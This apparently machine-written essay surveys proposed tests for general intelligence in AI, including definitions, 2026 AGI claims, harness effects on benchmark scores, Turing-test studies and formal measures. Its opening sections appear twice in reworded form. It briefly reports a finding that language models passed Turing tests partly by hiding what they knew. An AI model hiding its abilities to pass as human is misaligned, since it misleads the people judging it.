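# Tests for general intelligence in AI systems and the limits of benchmarks

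## What would a test for general intelligence have to show?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the range of cognitive abilities that people have. The term dates from the 1990s, and researchers have since proposed many ways to decide whether a system qualifies. The proposed tests include conversations, exams, unfamiliar puzzles, long tasks done without supervision, and actual jobs. No test is generally accepted, which has become awkward because prominent people in the industry now say that AGI is here.

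OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to judge whether Astra qualified. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes the briefing more fully. Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when asked whether this was a formal declaration, a "mission concept or spiritual concept." The question mattered because OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft had attached contractual consequences to AGI, though Brockman said the term no longer triggers anything.

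Five days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further and declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). In a post on X, he cited the pace of progress and the Nvidia hardware on which OpenAI trained Astra (Kanchwala, *'AGI Has Arrived': Nvidia's Jensen Huang Declares, Credits OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*). It was his second such declaration of the year. In the first, he pointed to the popularity of AI agents (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*).

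Neither man named a test. The AGI Society, a research association, replied on September 10 with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which points out that the two statements came without a definition or a threshold of evidence, and that no generally accepted empirical test exists. The society then compared Astra's results with a long list of tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. Astra had published scores for some of these tests, but nobody had tried it on others.

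### What each definition requires as evidence

There is no test for general intelligence partly because people mean different things by the term, and the differences are large enough to change what an examiner would have to do.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to Mark Gubrud, who used it in a 1997 paper about nanotechnology and military power. Gubrud meant systems that match or exceed the brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of operations" that would otherwise need a human mind, such as running a mine or planning a battle. Such a system did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. A test of this definition would replace the person with the system and check whether the operation still runs. Because the definition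 covers "essentially any" phase of operations, the examiner would need to repeat this across a wide sample of them.

The term then had a second, independent birth. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls editing a book with the provisional title "Real AI," judging that too controversial, and asking friends for something better. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence." Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only years afterwards. The name suited a group of researchers who thought their field had shrunk to single tasks such as chess, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*

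In that book Goertzel and his co-editor, Cassio Pennachin, described AGI as having some self-understanding and self-control, solving varied problems in varied settings, and learning to solve problems "that they didn't know about at the time of their creation." That last ability is hard to test with an ordinary examination, because the examiner needs problems that the builders could not have prepared for and has to watch the system learn to solve them. The definition does not mention human-level intelligence, which Goertzel told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, is "an arbitrary point."

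OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI differently, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." To test that, someone has to list the work people are paid for, decide how to weight it (for example, by jobs, hours or wages), and compare the system with the people who do it now. How the system acquired its skills is irrelevant. Definitions based on profit are cruder versions of this one. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* gives a second definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans," which Constantin (2026) cites in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. A system could be smarter than most people and still be unable to do a plumber's job, so it is not obvious which definition Brockman thought Astra had met. OpenAI has lately put less weight on the term, if heise online reads the company's new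 principles correctly in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests, disregards almost everything the charter counts. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the organization that runs those tests, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person does. A test of that ability needs tasks that are new to everyone and a record of how much experience each player needed to master them. Stored knowledge earns no credit and, if anything, interferes with the test, because prior knowledge of a task can mask how slowly a system learns.

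People who define AGI differently can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Suppose a company trains a system called Clerk on complete records of thousands of occupations. Clerk drafts contracts, keeps books, writes code and answers customers, all better than the staff did, so it meets the charter's definition. The staff then invent a card game. A new colleague plays passably after three hands, while Clerk needs four thousand. By Chollet's definition, Clerk is not close to AGI. By Goertzel and Pennachin's, it is doubtful whether Clerk qualifies, though it did eventually learn the game. By Gubrud's, the answer depends on how often a mine or a battle produces a situation nobody has recorded.

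Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that today's systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definitions. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under those based on levels of capability, a profile of human abilities, or skill acquisition, and the economic definitions gave no verdict for lack of evidence that the systems replace labor. One person did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may well be out of date, but the split between definitions is harder to dismiss. Aguilera Briones's explanation is that the best-known recent definitions "are three quantities" rather than rival estimates of one. Even a phrase like "better than the average human" leaves open which humans, at which tasks,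 and with how much help.

### Performance, range and learning

Much of the confusion clears up if we distinguish how well a system performs, how wide a range of tasks it can handle, and how readily it learns new ones.

A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at anything else. The first large language models, which produce text by predicting the next word, were barely articulate, as Musser puts it, but would attempt nearly any request. Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas concludes from that range that AGI arrived when machines acquired language. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, concludes that the same models do not qualify, because a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet first. I doubt these views really contradict each other, since the first is about what the models can attempt and the second is about how they learn.

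## What would a test for general intelligence have to show?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the range of cognitive abilities that people have. The term dates from the 1990s, and researchers have since proposed many ways to decide whether a system qualifies. These include holding a conversation with the system, setting it an examination, giving it puzzles it hasn't seen before, having it complete a long piece of work on its own, and giving it a job. No test is generally accepted, which has become awkward now that prominent people in the industry say AGI is here.

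OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. At a briefing, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, left it to users to judge whether Astra qualified, and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes more of the briefing, in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when asked whether he was formally declaring AGI, a "mission concept or spiritual concept." The question mattered because OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft had attached contractual consequences to AGI. Brockman said the term no longer triggers them.

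Five days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared outright that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). In a post on X, he cited the pace of progress and the Nvidia hardware on which OpenAI trained Astra, according to Kanchwala's *'AGI Has Arrived': Nvidia's Jensen Huang Declares, Credits OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* counts this as his second such declaration of the year; in the first, he had pointed to the popularity of AI agents.

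Neither man named a test. The AGI Society, a research association with its own conference and journal, replied on September 10. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that the two statements came without a definition or a threshold of evidence, and that no generally accepted empirical test exists. The society instead compared Astra's results against a long list of tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. Astra had scores on some of them but had never been tried on others.

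### What each definition requires as evidence

There is no test for general intelligence partly because people's definitions of the term differ enough to change what an examiner would have to do.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to Mark Gubrud, who used it in a 1997 paper about nanotechnology and military power. Gubrud meant systems that match or exceed the brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of operations" that would otherwise need a human mind, such as running a mine or planning a battle. Such a system did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. To test for general intelligence in this sense, an examiner would replace a person with the system and check whether the work still gets done. The examiner would need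 to do this for a wide sample of operations, because the definition covers "essentially any" of them.

The term then had a second, independent birth. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls editing a book with the provisional title "Real AI," judging that too controversial, and asking friends for something better. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence." Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only years afterwards. The name suited researchers who thought their field had shrunk to single tasks such as chess, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*

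In that book Goertzel and his co-editor, Cassio Pennachin, described AGI as having some self-understanding and self-control, solving varied problems in varied settings, and learning to solve problems "that they didn't know about at the time of their creation." The last ability is hard to test with an ordinary exam, because the examiner needs problems that the builders could not have prepared for and has to watch the system learn to solve them. The definition does not mention human level, which Goertzel told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, is "an arbitrary point."

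OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." To test that, someone has to list the kinds of paid work, decide how to weight them (for example by jobs, hours or wages), and compare the system with the people who do the work now. How the system acquired its skills doesn't matter. Definitions based on profit are cruder versions of this one. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* gives a second definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans," which Constantin (2026) cites in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. A system could be smarter than most people and still need constant supervision at work, so it is not obvious which definition Brockman thought Astra had met. OpenAI has lately put less weight on the term AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI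 redefines its mission* (2026).

François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests, gives almost no weight to what the charter counts. ARC Prize, which runs those tests, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Testing for this requires tasks that are new to everyone and a record of how much experience each player needed to master them. Stored knowledge earns no credit and can even get in the way, since prior familiarity with a task can hide how slowly a system learns.

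People could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Suppose a company trains a system called Clerk on complete records of thousands of occupations. Clerk drafts contracts, keeps books, writes code and answers customers without supervision, and does all of this better than the staff did. It outperforms people at most paid work, so it satisfies the charter. Then the staff invent a card game. A new colleague plays passably after three hands, while Clerk needs four thousand. By Chollet's definition, Clerk is far from AGI. By Goertzel and Pennachin's, its status is doubtful, since it did eventually learn the game. By Gubrud's, the answer depends on how often situations that nobody has recorded arise in a mine or a battle.

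In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) checked the claim that today's systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. The claim held up under definitions based on task performance, but failed under those based on levels of capability, a profile of human abilities or skill acquisition. The economic definitions gave no verdict because there wasn't enough evidence that the systems replace labor. One person did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts may well be out of date, but the disagreement between definitions is harder to dismiss. Aguilera Briones explains it by arguing that the most cited recent definitions describe three different quantities rather than giving rival estimates of one. Even a phrase like "better than the average human" leaves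 open which humans, at which tasks, and with how much help.

### Performance, range and learning

Much of the confusion clears up if we distinguish how well a system performs, how wide a range of tasks it performs well on, and how readily it learns new things.

A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and useless at anything else. The first large language models, which produce text by predicting the next word, were barely articulate, as Musser puts it, but general. Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas concludes from that range that AGI arrived when machines acquired language. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, argues that the same kind of model does not qualify because of how it learns: a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet first. They could both be right about the machines, since they are using different criteria for general intelligence.

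Range is probably the hardest of these to measure. An examiner can measure performance with a task and learning with a new task, but measuring range requires deciding what the full range of tasks is. Google DeepMind's 2023 "Levels of AGI" framework graded performance and range separately and rated ChatGPT as "emerging". But Scientific American reports that the framework did not settle which tasks to use or how many of them separate a general system from a narrow one.

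The psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," because cognitive abilities can conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly, and for related reasons they plan badly. If she is right, a test has no single thing to detect. Examiners could still measure and report performance, range and learning separately, but they couldn't give a yes-or-no verdict on general intelligence.

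### From tasks to scores

Most of the evidence about general intelligence in AI systems comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as 200 bar exam questions scored by the number of correct answers.

A model's score of 70% on those questions is good or bad only by comparison, usually with a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. The choice of group matters because 70% might be higher than law students score but lower than practicing lawyers do. Burnell and colleagues would use a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, working with the same instructions and tools as the AI. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that come without instructions. Its baseline for each level was the median number of actions among the people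 who completed it. That median excludes anyone who gave up, so it is a higher standard than the typical person's performance. ARC Prize can therefore state that humans can solve every game, while OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates the average human tester's efficiency score at 48%.

If the bar questions and their answers have been on a website for years, the model may have been trained on them. The presence of test items or close variants in a system's training data is called contamination. It is one reason Mitchell distrusts human examinations as tests of machines, since a model gets the same mark whether it reasoned its way to an answer or reproduced one. The standard remedy is a held-out test set, which the examiners keep from the public and from developers. ARC Prize, for instance, lets anyone play 25 demonstration games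 but bases its headline scores on other games. Even held-out items can leak, because testing a commercial model generally means sending them to the company's servers.

A clean test can still measure the wrong thing. Burnell and colleagues imagine a test of memory for historical events that lets the system search the internet. The score would reflect how well the system searches. The test would lack construct validity, meaning that it would not measure the ability its makers claim it measures.

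AI systems can also be jagged, meaning that they are very strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find no harder. Computers have long done calculations that defeat most people, while most robots still struggle to fold laundry. More recently, GPT-5.6 Sol, a predecessor of Astra, solved a longstanding problem in mathematics, the cycle double cover conjecture, and then scored 7.8% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. The gap between those results looks extreme, though part of it turned out to have another cause.

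### The model or the whole system?

OpenAI's engineers went through Sol's failed games and found a problem in the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can use during a test. It deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When the engineers kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting old moves, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

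Astra showed a similar gap in September. At maximum reasoning effort, it scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, in which a model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself, and 98.6% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concedes that a much-repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, used a different harness for each model, and that the outlet's own launch coverage had repeated the comparison.

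Which score to use depends on what one wants to know. Burnell and colleagues favor testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together, the parts may not be separable, and nobody uses the bare model. They add that the human brain has modules too. But they acknowledge a drawback: a better harness then counts as greater intelligence, as if a calculator made its user more intelligent. OpenAI recommends testing with the settings in its own products, which suits OpenAI but also reflects what customers get. ARC Prize also wants results with the plain harness, because it tests every company's model under the same conditions and because, in ARC Prize's view, a real AGI should manage under those conditions. It now publishes both scores with labels, which seems sensible.

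Tools complicate the comparison with humans in the same way. In another ARC-AGI-3 setup, Astra could run code, and it wrote maze solvers and planners for particular games. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats Astra's results in this setup as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

A test must also make clear which system it is assessing, because achievements by two systems can't be combined to show that either one is general. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society, writing while the proof was still under independent scrutiny, notes that by OpenAI's account, a stronger internal model produced the solution and Astra was used only afterwards, to formalize and verify it.

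### From a score to generality

Anyone who calls a system generally intelligent because of its test results infers first that the results reflect an ability, and then that the ability is general.

With people, we can usually infer an ability from a test score, and other abilities from that one. Those who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others, a pattern that many psychologists attribute to a common "g factor" (the cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan is among those who dispute this). A candidate who passes the bar examination can presumably also follow a recipe and notice that a client is upset. Mitchell warns that a machine with the same score may be able to do none of this. If the test is contaminated or the task is poorly chosen, the score may not reflect the ability it is meant to measure. Even when the ability is real, AI abilities are jagged, so the machine may lack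 others that usually accompany it in people.

With OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in games designed to be unfamiliar. This is good evidence that it can work out new rules quickly. ARC Prize still declines to call Astra AGI. Its games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, which much of the world lacks.

Failures can also be hard to interpret. Burnell and colleagues divide human cognition into ten faculties and argue that a system that lags behind people in even one of them clearly lacks human generality, while a system in the 99th percentile on all ten would still need further scrutiny. That is right in principle, but Sol's failing score of 7.8% partly reflected two settings in the harness, not just how well the model could learn.

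## Which single challenges have been proposed, and have any been met?

A single challenge could avoid the problems with benchmark scores if it were so demanding that only a generally intelligent system could meet it. Researchers have proposed several such challenges since 1950. AI systems have now passed the oldest and most famous, the Turing test, an achievement that "barely made the news," according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*.

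### Turing's imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing thought the question "can machines think?" was too vague to answer, and in 1950 he proposed replacing it with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and each tries to convince the judge that it is the person. The machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. Turing reasoned that a conversation can turn to almost any subject, so the machine would need to imitate people on nearly all of them. If nobody could tell the two apart, there would be no grounds for calling only the person intelligent.

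Turing left the details of his test vague. He predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questioning. The organizers of a 2014 event treated this prediction as a pass mark and announced a success when Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled a third of the judges.

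Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, set a stricter standard, under which judges must do no better than chance. For the main experiment, which they first reported in 2025, they recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human. The judge chatted with the human and an AI side by side for up to five minutes, then decided which was the human. The AI was one of three language models or ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, which the researchers included to check that judges could spot a weak machine. In some rounds, the researchers instructed the language model to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

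Across 1,023 games, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time with those instructions. Since 50% would mean that judges couldn't tell the difference, they found GPT-4.5 more convincingly human than the humans. Meta's Llama 3.1, with the same persona, got 56%. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 got 36% and Llama 38%. ELIZA got 23%. A replication with 15-minute conversations and 205 new participants gave 59% for GPT-5, 56% for Llama and 17% for ELIZA, so the result does not seem to depend on giving judges little time. It might still depend on who the judges are. Jones and Bergen suggest trying expert judges, cash incentives, practice with feedback, and hours-long conversations.

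Most researchers did not accept the pass as proof of AGI. The results support their view, because the scores didn't follow intelligence very closely. GPT-4o without the persona scored 21%, about the same as ELIZA, even though GPT-4o could write working programs and answer questions on most subjects and ELIZA could do neither. GPT-4.5's score doubled when it got better instructions, though its knowledge and reasoning ability hadn't changed.

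The judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Ignorance was among the better signs that a witness was human, so a model did well partly by hiding what it knew. Some judges took ELIZA for the human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness, specifically how well a witness fits the judge's idea of a human. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making humanlike mistakes, which is not the kind of intelligence he thinks Turing had in mind.

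Some researchers give the pass more weight. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, count it as part of the evidence that AI systems are already generally intelligent "by reasonable standards" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that they move from general intelligence to AGI as if the two were the same. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that similar behavior can come from very different processes. Psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the birds could then sort new photographs, but nobody concluded that the birds could reason abstractly. This shows that five minutes of small talk is thin evidence of general intelligence, though not that language models lack it.

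### The Lovelace test

Ada Lovelace wrote in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer, could not originate anything. In 2001 Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed a test based on her remark. A system passes if it can repeatedly produce something that its designers cannot explain from its design and that isn't the result of a hardware fault. The idea is that if the designers can explain how the system produced a story or a melody, the originality is theirs.

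For this test, as for Turing's, the AGI Society lists only "prior GPT evidence" and no result for GPT-6 Astra. It is hard to say what would count as passing. In 2001 a typical program consisted of rules that someone had written, so an output that its author couldn't explain would have been remarkable. The developers of a language model write a training procedure, which adjusts the billions of numbers that produce the model's behavior. They can explain in general terms why the model writes stories, but usually not why it wrote a particular one. Every model therefore fails if a general explanation is enough, while nearly every model, including quite bad ones, passes if the explanation has to be detailed. A model could also pass this year and fail next year because researchers had learned more about how it works.

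### Coffee, a degree, and whether a test needs a body

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a robot enters an ordinary house it has never seen and makes a cup of coffee. It has to find the machine, the coffee, the water and a mug, and work out how to use them. Most adults can do this with little thought, but it takes a good deal of everyday knowledge, and the robot can't memorize the kitchen beforehand.

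Ben Goertzel's robot student has to enroll at a university, take classes in the same way as the human students, and earn a degree. Here the reasoning is about breadth and time, since a degree requires years of learning new material, working with other people, and recovering from mistakes. (Nils Nilsson's employment test and Andrew Ng's Turing-AGI test apply similar reasoning to jobs.)

Nobody appears to have run either test as described. Language models do very well on exams, and GPT-4 scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, but exams are only part of being a student. The evidence on the coffee test is indirect. *Alan’s conservative countdown to AGI* reports results from July 2026 for Gemini Robotics 2, a Google DeepMind model that can control a whole humanoid robot. The robot unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts, screwed one in in 36%, and sealed a ziplock bag in 40%. A robot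 with those success rates might well manage to make coffee sometimes, but doing so in an unfamiliar kitchen takes many such steps, and one failure can ruin the attempt.

Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that AGI originally meant a machine that could do any task a person could, including making coffee or fixing a car. Anyone who still uses the term that way, or defines it to include all paid work, has to test physical skill. But as a test of intelligence, the coffee challenge mixes up understanding the kitchen with manual dexterity. A person with paralysis who can't make coffee is no less intelligent for it, and a robot may know exactly what to do but drop the mug because its fingers are clumsy. An examiner could separate the two abilities by letting the AI see the kitchen through a camera and direct a person who follows its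 instructions literally, so that a failure would be much better evidence of what the AI doesn't understand.

### Ten tasks and a bet

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a bet made in December 2024 between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They agreed on ten tasks. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. They left out physical tasks because they didn't want the bet to depend on unpredictable advances in robotics.

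Four of the tasks are things an ordinary adult might do:

- Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and answer questions about its characters and plot.
- Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
- Write short biographies and obituaries, as good as those in the *New York Times*, without making anything up.
- Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.

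Two require expert skill: writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. The last four are at the limit of what people can do: writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays good enough for an Oscar, making scientific discoveries good enough for a Nobel Prize, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The first three of these must be done with little or no human involvement.

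A panel of judges will decide, and may treat a task as done if AI could do it at modest cost, for instance with a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. The system may be partly tailored to each task, but ten separate systems wouldn't count. Spreading the challenge over ten tasks makes it harder to pass with one trick. One odd result is that a system that did the first six tasks would need only two of the last four, so it could pass with proofs and discoveries without writing a decent screenplay.

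The panel has announced no decisions, and the deadline is a year away. In early 2025, forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction site, gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning (Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*), but much has happened since. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the video game task, although those games are small. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, had verified the result. The proof is surely a major enough discovery to qualify, and it also strengthens the case on the proof task. But Alpöge guided the approach, so the judges would have to decide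 how much human involvement is "little." The proof task also requires converting all 20 papers in a set drawn from different areas of mathematics.

In September the economist Basil Halperin told Fortune that by the standard of these tasks "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI" (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). GPT-5.6 had moved his old iTunes playlists to Spotify for him, but he had to supervise it for three hours. Halperin may be right about the systems, but Marcus and Brundage wrote only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, not that fewer would rule it out. We usually consider people generally intelligent even though very few of them can write a prizewinning novel.

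### A formula for intelligence

Every challenge so far depends on someone's choice of tasks. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to remove that choice by including every task a computer could set. They wanted a definition that would apply equally to people, dogs, robots and chatbots.

They start with an agent, which they call π, and an environment, μ. The agent acts, and the environment responds with an observation and a reward. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent and everything else is the environment. Almost any puzzle, exam or game fits this description. The agent's intelligence, Υ(π), is then

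Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment that a computer program can describe.

V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment. Legg and Hutter allow only environments where the total reward is at most 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.

K(μ) is the complexity of the environment μ, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros is long but has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) weights each environment by its complexity, so each extra bit halves the weight.

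Infinitely many environments can't all count equally in a sum, so they must be weighted. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people say 10 when asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but that answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to relate intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

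A toy case shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose there are only two environments, each a game of ten presses on a left or right button, where each correct press earns 0.1. In the first, left is always correct, and the shortest program for the game is 3 bits long. In the second, the correct button alternates, and the shortest program is 4 bits long. (Real programs would be much longer.) The weights are therefore 1/8 and 1/16.

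An agent that always presses left earns 1.0 in the first game and 0.5 in the second, so its score is 1/8 × 1.0 + 1/16 × 0.5 ≈ 0.156. An agent that learns by experimenting wastes one press in each game and earns 0.9 in both, so its score is higher, as we would hope, at 1/8 × 0.9 + 1/16 × 0.9 ≈ 0.169.

If the alternating game instead takes 6 bits, its weight is only 1/64. The agent that always presses left then scores about 0.133 and the learner about 0.127, which reverses their ranking even though neither agent has changed. This matters because a program's length depends on the language it is written in, and the definition does not specify one correct language. With infinitely many environments, the learner would have many more chances to benefit from learning, but the choice of language would still affect the scores.

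Nobody can compute the measure exactly. To know K(μ), one has to rule out every shorter program. However long one waits, some of those programs will still be running, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine whether a program will ever stop. The sum also has infinitely many terms, and an agent's interaction with an environment may never end. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as computable only asymptotically, meaning that a calculation can keep getting closer to the answer without ever finishing.

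José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a practical substitute in 2010, the anytime intelligence test. They replaced K with a measure of complexity that can be computed because it also counts a program's running time. An examiner generates a limited sample of environments and leaves out those in which the agent's actions soon stop making a difference. Rewards can be positive or negative, so that a random agent averages zero.

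The test begins with simple environments and very little time. The environments get harder if the agent does well and easier if it does badly. The examiner can stop at any time (hence "anytime") and have a score, though a longer test gives a more reliable one. The same procedure can therefore test agents that differ enormously in speed and ability, which the AGI Society notes was one of its aims.

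In 2011, Hernández-Orallo's group gave a simplified version of the test to people and to Q-learning, a basic learning algorithm that can't hold a conversation or plan a trip. The people and the algorithm scored about the same. The test's small, randomly generated environments contain no language or other people, and few of the regularities that people are good at exploiting. The test therefore avoids a bias towards human tasks, but it misses much of what people mean by intelligence.

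### Did the critics move the goalposts?

According to Scientific American, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that whenever machines acquire an ability that had seemed uniquely human, people dismiss it as merely mechanical. Chen and colleagues similarly criticize skeptics who always predict that machines will fail at tasks just beyond what current systems can do. A view that no success could count against is not much of a scientific theory. The usual reply is that the challenges were poor proxies for general intelligence from the start.

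We can check this reply against what people said before a machine succeeded. For the Turing test, it mostly holds up. Critics worried about gullible judges long before GPT-4.5, and people's reactions to ELIZA in the 1960s gave them good reason to.

In 1979 Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might get bored and prefer to discuss poetry. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but it could do nothing except play chess. Legg and Hutter point out that if someone had changed the rules, Kasparov would still have been formidable, while Deep Blue would have been useless without its engineers. The match showed that a program could play chess at that level without general intelligence, so it was right to drop chess as a test, even though it had looked like a good one to a thoughtful person.

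The complaint has less force against critics who say in advance what would change their minds, as some do. The mathematician Daniel Litt, for example, bet against AI producing a paper worthy of a prestigious journal, and conceded in 2026 (Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*). It is harder to judge whether the complaint applies to Marcus. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses him of helping to develop one definition of AGI and then, after Astra, shifting the debate to the ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. The ten tasks predate the definition, so he didn't invent a harder test in response to Astra. But someone with two published standards can always cite the one that hasn't been met, and Forrester is right that some of the tasks are far beyond most people.

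Science News also reports that, as robotics lagged, many people in the field narrowed AGI from any human task to tasks done at a computer, and more recently to most of the economically valuable ones. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse those who say AGI has arrived of weakening the term in this way. There may be good reasons to leave out physical work, but doing so still changes the standard and makes AGI easier to claim.

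## Does wide knowledge show general intelligence?

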